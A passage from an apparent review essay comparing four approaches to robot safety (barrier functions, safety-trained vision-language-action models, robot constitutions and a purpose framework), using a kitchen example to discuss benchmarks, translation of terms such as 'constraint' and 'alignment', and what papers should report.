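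Google DeepMind's later tests are closer to a robot's work. One part of *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* measures how often a model violates a particular robot body's limits. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, summarises the benchmark's results as three gaps. Models understood danger better in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits, and small models that can run on the robot did worse than large ones in the cloud. The last gap matters near a hot stove, where a robot may not have time to wait for a response from the cloud.

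*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and resumed work once the area was clear, which is directly relevant to the person in the kitchen. They don't say how often this worked, and Google DeepMind's warning that its stopping feature is not a guaranteed safety system still matters.

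### A purpose for the counter

In the purpose framework, the user might give the robot the purpose "nothing left on the counter" and the avoidance purpose "plastic on a hot surface". The robot would work out which arrangements of the board, mug and pan satisfy both purposes and learn the movements needed to produce them. It would be aligned if the same arrangements satisfied the user.

Of the four approaches, only this one addresses what the robot should do when it is idle. If the user also asked it to learn to handle kitchenware, it could practise overnight with wet mugs rather than spoons.

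The framework handles the board naturally, because a board on a stove is a state of the world. It handles the person less well, because Baldassarre and colleagues cover only end states. The counter could end up clear even if the arm had brushed past her face.

The evidence is also the thinnest. The most direct experiment, with the coloured cubes, gave the robot nothing to avoid.

### The same six questions

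The six questions in the table come from disagreements about autonomy, alignment and evidence among the communities that study robots. No single source contains all six, and someone with different interests might add a question about cost or speed.

| Question | Barrier function | Safety-trained VLA | Robot constitution | Purpose framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | An engineer sets the limit, and the task comes from elsewhere | Developers write the reward and costs, and a user gives the instruction | A user gives the instruction, and whoever edits the rules decides what the robot refuses | Designers and users state purposes |
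| What is fixed at design? | The formula, the margin and the rate constant | The reward, the costs and the budget | The rules, until someone edits them | Built-in needs and ways of learning |
| What is learned? | Nothing in the basic version | The policy, and in ShieldVLA also an estimate of future safety | The rules, if a model generates them from scenes, and the model's judgement | Missions, goals and skills |
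| What must agree with what? | Every movement with the inequality | The average cost with the budget | The model's verdicts with human labels | The states that satisfy the robot with those that satisfy the person |
| What counts as failure? | The gripper comes closer than 0.5 m | The robot exceeds its budget or doesn't finish the task | A verdict differs from the human label | The two sets of states differ, or the robot lacks the skill |
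| What evidence do researchers offer? | A proof under stated assumptions, and simulated tests of learned versions | Simulated runs | Answers to test questions, and some robot demonstrations | Definitions, imagined scenarios and a small simulated experiment |

The four approaches do different jobs, as the first row shows, so it makes little sense to ask which is best overall. A barrier function has no task of its own, so a robot with only a barrier function would leave the counter as it was. A constitution can rule out an instruction but can't move a mug. One robot could use all four, with a purpose to guide its learning, a constitution to check its plans, a VLA to move its arm and a barrier function to slow the arm near people. Google DeepMind similarly compares its own safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most accidents.

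The deeper difference, shown in the fourth row, is that only the constitution and the purpose framework directly compare the robot's judgement or objectives with a person's. The barrier function h does not depend on what the person in the kitchen thinks about plastic. A speed limit doesn't need to take that opinion into account, but because h ignores it, even a perfect barrier function would not make a robot aligned in most senses of the word.

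The evidence in the last row is hard to rank. A proof is stronger than a simulation if its assumptions hold, but it can become irrelevant if somebody walks faster than it assumes. Questions about many kinds of danger cover far more of what could go wrong in a kitchen, but the 84.3% score on them would be far too low as a reliability figure for a brake.

### Which terms translate?

"Policy", "state" and "reward" mean much the same in whichever of the four approaches they appear. The safety margin also translates well between control theory and ShieldVLA. For a simple simulated car, Tayal and Nambi define it as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safe distance, the same formula as h in the kitchen example. If the gripper is 0.4 m from the person, both margins are −0.1, and ShieldVLA's cost, which is the size of the violation, is 0.1.

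A distance can be translated into SafeVLA's kind of cost but can't be recovered from it. If a developer added a cost of 1 for every moment that the gripper was within half a metre of a person, the cost would be 1 at both 0.4 m and 0.1 m. ShieldVLA's margin also loses information when it comes from scored pictures, because the result is no longer in metres.

"Unsafe set" and the state-goal of an avoidance purpose can refer to the same states. But treating them as equivalent loses the timing, because only the barrier function requires the robot to stay out of those states at every moment.

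"Constraint" is more misleading, because every approach seems to have one. Suppose SafeVLA has an average cost limit of 1 and finishes 99 runs with no cost and one run with a cost of 100. The average is 1, so the robot has met its constraint. A control engineer would say that it badly violated its constraint in that one run. In a constitution, a constraint is a sentence that a model has to interpret, and in the purpose framework it may be an absolute rule or just a high priority.

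"Alignment" is the hardest term to translate between approaches. Zhang and colleagues define it as behaviour in line with human intentions and values, but their safety training controls two kinds of cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) classes SafeVLA as a "policy-level alignment" method and uses barrier functions as a rival method for comparison. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) uses "preference alignment" to mean a stage of training that draws on people's choices between attempts or the results of physical trials. None of these uses means agreement between two sets of states.

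ASIMOV's alignment rate and the purpose framework's triangular alignment can be partly translated into each other. If each test question described one state of a kitchen, the alignment rate would estimate how often the robot and people classified states in the same way. Triangular alignment would then correspond to a rate of 100% over all possible states. But ASIMOV's questions are mostly about instructions and deliberately include many dangerous situations, and its human labels combine the votes of several people. A robot with a rate of 84.3% could therefore do better or worse in one person's kitchen.

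### What papers would have to report

Most of these translation problems arise because a paper gives a summary number without the information behind it. Researchers could keep their own words if they also reported:

- who set the objective, and whose judgements they used as labels
- every safety limit, with its number, its unit and the reason for it
- whether each limit applies at every moment, on average or only at the end
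- how many runs were successful and safe, successful but unsafe, unsuccessful but safe, and neither
- the worst violation as well as the average
- the assumptions behind any guarantee, such as how fast a person may move
- how many runs there were, and whether they took place in simulation or on a real robot

The four counts would have prevented the confusion over SafeVLA, because readers can use them to calculate a success rate under either definition without agreeing on what "success" should mean. Suppose 100 runs include 60 safe successes, 25 unsafe successes, 5 safe failures and 10 unsafe failures. The success rate is 85% by Zhang and colleagues' definition and 60% by Tayal and Nambi's, and the safety rate is 65%.

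Publishing the limits would be a bigger change. Fan and colleagues list published limits for only three of the eleven other approaches they compare. Two don't publish theirs, and the public descriptions of the remaining six don't specify any. Fan and colleagues' own limits include 200 newtons for contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for an object in the gripper and 5 mm for nudging something that isn't part of the task. Anyone who finds 5 mm too strict can recalculate the results with a different limit.

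They also report severity, because forces of 201 and 500 newtons both exceed the 200-newton limit, but only the second is likely to break the mug. Their score rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit or more, so these forces score 0.005 and 1. Sinha and colleagues also call for safety measures that distinguish serious failures from trivial ones.

Robots that learn without a fixed list of tasks would need an extra entry describing what they practised when nobody had given them a task, and how much of that practice was useful or forbidden. The four counts can't capture this, because a robot that practises balancing spoons unprompted has no assigned task to succeed or fail at.

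Much of this would take little work in simulation, because the software already tracks the position of every object. Distance to people would take more, since the scenes Fan and colleagues use contain no people.
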